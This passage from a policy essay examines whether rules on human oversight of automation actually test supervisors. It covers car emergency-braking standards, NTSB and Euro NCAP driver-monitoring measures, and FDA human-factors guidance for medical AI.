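Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) accept much of Green's diagnosis in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, and they judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They propose several layers of oversight, in which one person corrects individual outputs as they appear, others look for patterns over weeks, and a compliance officer enforces the rules. On the ward, someone in the second layer could sample the suppressed alarms, which a nurse on shift has no time to do. Their template for documenting who does what would help an organisation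 notice an unassigned function, but a completed template is not evidence of reduced harm.

Green's critics could also object that his standard is too demanding. Unaided officials make mistakes too, and a long approval process could delay a system that would make fewer. Few organisations could run anything like the Swedish mammography trial. But the required evidence could depend on the stakes. A test with 30 silent errors costs little to run and is enough to reveal supervisors who miss more than half of them. An agency that can't run even that test has little basis for promising the public that a person is in control.

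### Automatic braking in US cars

The main US rule relevant to the BlueCruise crashes tests the machine. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024, requires automatic emergency braking and forward collision warning on new cars and light trucks. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, summarise its main demands:

- avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph
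- brake automatically for an imminent collision with a vehicle at up to 90 mph, and with a pedestrian at up to 45 mph
- detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness

In the standard's tests with a stopped car, the system has to avoid contact without help only up to about 50 mph. In the faster runs, up to 62 mph, the test driver presses the brake after the warning. Neither Ford driver braked. Above 62 mph the system must still apply the brakes, but the standard doesn't test how much speed it removes. The only tests in darkness use pedestrian dummies, so braking for a vehicle ahead is tested only in daylight. A car could therefore pass every test and still hit a stopped car at 74 mph at night.

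*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024) describes amendments that clarified the warning signals and corrected an error in a pedestrian test. A carmakers' association that had called the standard "disastrous" challenged it in court in January 2025, and the case was on hold as of April 2026.

Major carmakers must still comply with the automatic emergency braking rule by 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving that date to 1 September 2031, with a year longer for small manufacturers. One reason, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is that 2025 models struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The agency is also asking for evidence on the danger of unexpected braking.

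*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary. The agency's concern about false braking is reasonable, but its results are also a warning for anyone using hands-free driving now. Both Ford crashes happened at high speed in low light, conditions in which drivers are still the main safeguard.

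The proposal would add procedures for checking that a braking system can detect its own malfunctions and alert the driver. That would reduce one kind of silent failure, but it wouldn't help when a working system fails to recognise a stopped car.

### The safety board's recommendations

In letters dated 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked for changes that closely matched its investigators' findings. It asked NHTSA to require driver monitoring that adds up short glances away from the road and can distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it. It also wants cars with partial automation to record alerts and system faults, and to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes. The board made similar requests to Ford about driver monitoring, and also asked it to make BlueCruise work only with emergency braking on and to limit speeding more tightly.

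The most far-reaching recommendation asks the Department of Transportation for nonbinding guidelines that include maximum speeds for partial automation, based on what the whole system can do. A carmaker that followed them would have to determine whether the driver or the automation would brake for a stopped car at 75 mph, and lower the maximum speed if neither could be relied on to do so.

The board asked for replies within 90 days, by mid-July. BlueCruise version 1.4, which requires emergency braking to be on, meets part of one recommendation. NHTSA's November proposal concerns braking and would not require driver monitoring.

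In 2017 the board asked federal regulators to define what data cars should record about automated control and to have manufacturers report crashes and miles driven with it in use. The board has now closed those recommendations, classifying the regulators' response as "unacceptable action", and replaced them with new ones.

Even if regulators adopted all the driver-monitoring features, they would know only that the car can detect where the driver is looking. The San Antonio driver apparently looked up after an alert and still didn't react to the stopped Honda. Someone would have to test drivers to find out how often they notice a hazard after such an alert.

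### Ratings for driver monitoring

Consumer ratings set stricter standards for driver monitoring than US law does, but carmakers can ignore them if they accept a bad score. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, set the 10-second limit on accumulated short glances, which Ford's timer would not have met. It also expects a warning after a single look away lasting three to four seconds.

Euro NCAP also grades driver assistance in a way that penalises overtrust. In its 2020 method, it scored how well the car assisted the driver and how well it kept the driver engaged. The engagement score included whether the marketing was misleading. Only the lower of the two scores counted towards the total. A Tesla Model 3 got 87 for assistance and 36 for engagement, so only the 36 counted. With another 95 for its safety backup, it totalled 131, and Euro NCAP graded it "moderate".

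The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, published its first ratings of partial automation safeguards on 12 March 2024, nine days after the Philadelphia crash. It checks whether the car monitors the driver's gaze and hands, how quickly alerts escalate, and whether the automation works with emergency braking turned off. Of 14 systems, it rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, including BlueCruise on the Mach-E.

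These ratings show that testers can find weak monitoring without waiting for a crash investigation. They don't show how many crashes better monitoring prevents.

### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration comes closer to asking for proof that people can use a device safely. Its 2016 guidance on human factors describes a validation test in which representative users work with the final design under realistic conditions. They perform every critical task, meaning any task that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. The guidance recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, such as nurses and patients. The manufacturer then investigates the causes of any errors. The guidance sets no fixed pass mark and isn't legally binding, though manufacturers have good reason to follow it.

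The guidance has no general requirement to show users wrong AI output during testing. That depends on whether the manufacturer lists "notice that the AI is wrong" as a critical task. A manufacturer that overrates its AI could leave this task out, just as the warehouse's designers saw no need for a camera on the load. An FDA reviewer may object, but only after noticing that the task is missing.

Fifteen people are enough to find a large problem. If users miss a silent error 40% of the time and each of the 15 sees one, about six will miss it. If users miss it 5% of the time, there is a 46% chance that all 15 will catch it. Even if all 15 do, the lower 95% confidence bound on the catch rate is only about 82%.

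For software that marks possible abnormalities on medical images, the FDA may also expect a study of how well doctors read images with and without it. The software makes mistakes on some of those images, so the doctors encounter wrong output. The overall result can still hide that doctors find fewer of the cancers the software doesn't mark, unless the manufacturer reports those cancers separately.

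US law also exempts some software from medical device rules because a professional is expected to check it. Since 2016, software that gives clinicians recommendations can be exempt if the clinicians can independently review the basis for those recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. Clinicians must be able to check the recommendations, but developers don't have to measure whether they do. Green's criticism applies strongly here, since the law treats the presence of a supervisor as a reason to require less evidence.

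### Which rules would have exposed a gap

The verdicts in this table assume that the rule had been in force and that the company had followed it.

| Rule | Would it have exposed a gap before release? |
| --- | --- |
| GDPR Article 22 | No. It limits decisions made without people but doesn't test the people |
| AI Act Article 26 | No. It makes the deployer assign a competent person |
| AI Act Article 14 | Probably on the ward, because the provider would have to explain how nurses can monitor suppressed alarms. It might not show that nurses with a log still miss them |
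| Standard 127 | Only in part. It could reveal weak braking at up to 62 mph, but has no test with a stopped car at night |
| Euro NCAP's glance test | Yes for the San Antonio car's timer, but not for a driver who looks up and fails to notice the hazard |
| FDA human factors test | Only if the manufacturer includes silent AI errors among the tasks |
| FDA reading study | Yes, if the manufacturer reports the AI's misses separately |

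Regulators could improve several of these rules without writing new laws. The European oversight standard could require a test of the system and its human supervisor together that includes silent errors. The FDA could ask applicants for separate results on the cases their software gets wrong. NHTSA could add a stopped car at night to its braking tests and publish the highest speed at which each model avoids it, even while the deadline for passing is years away.
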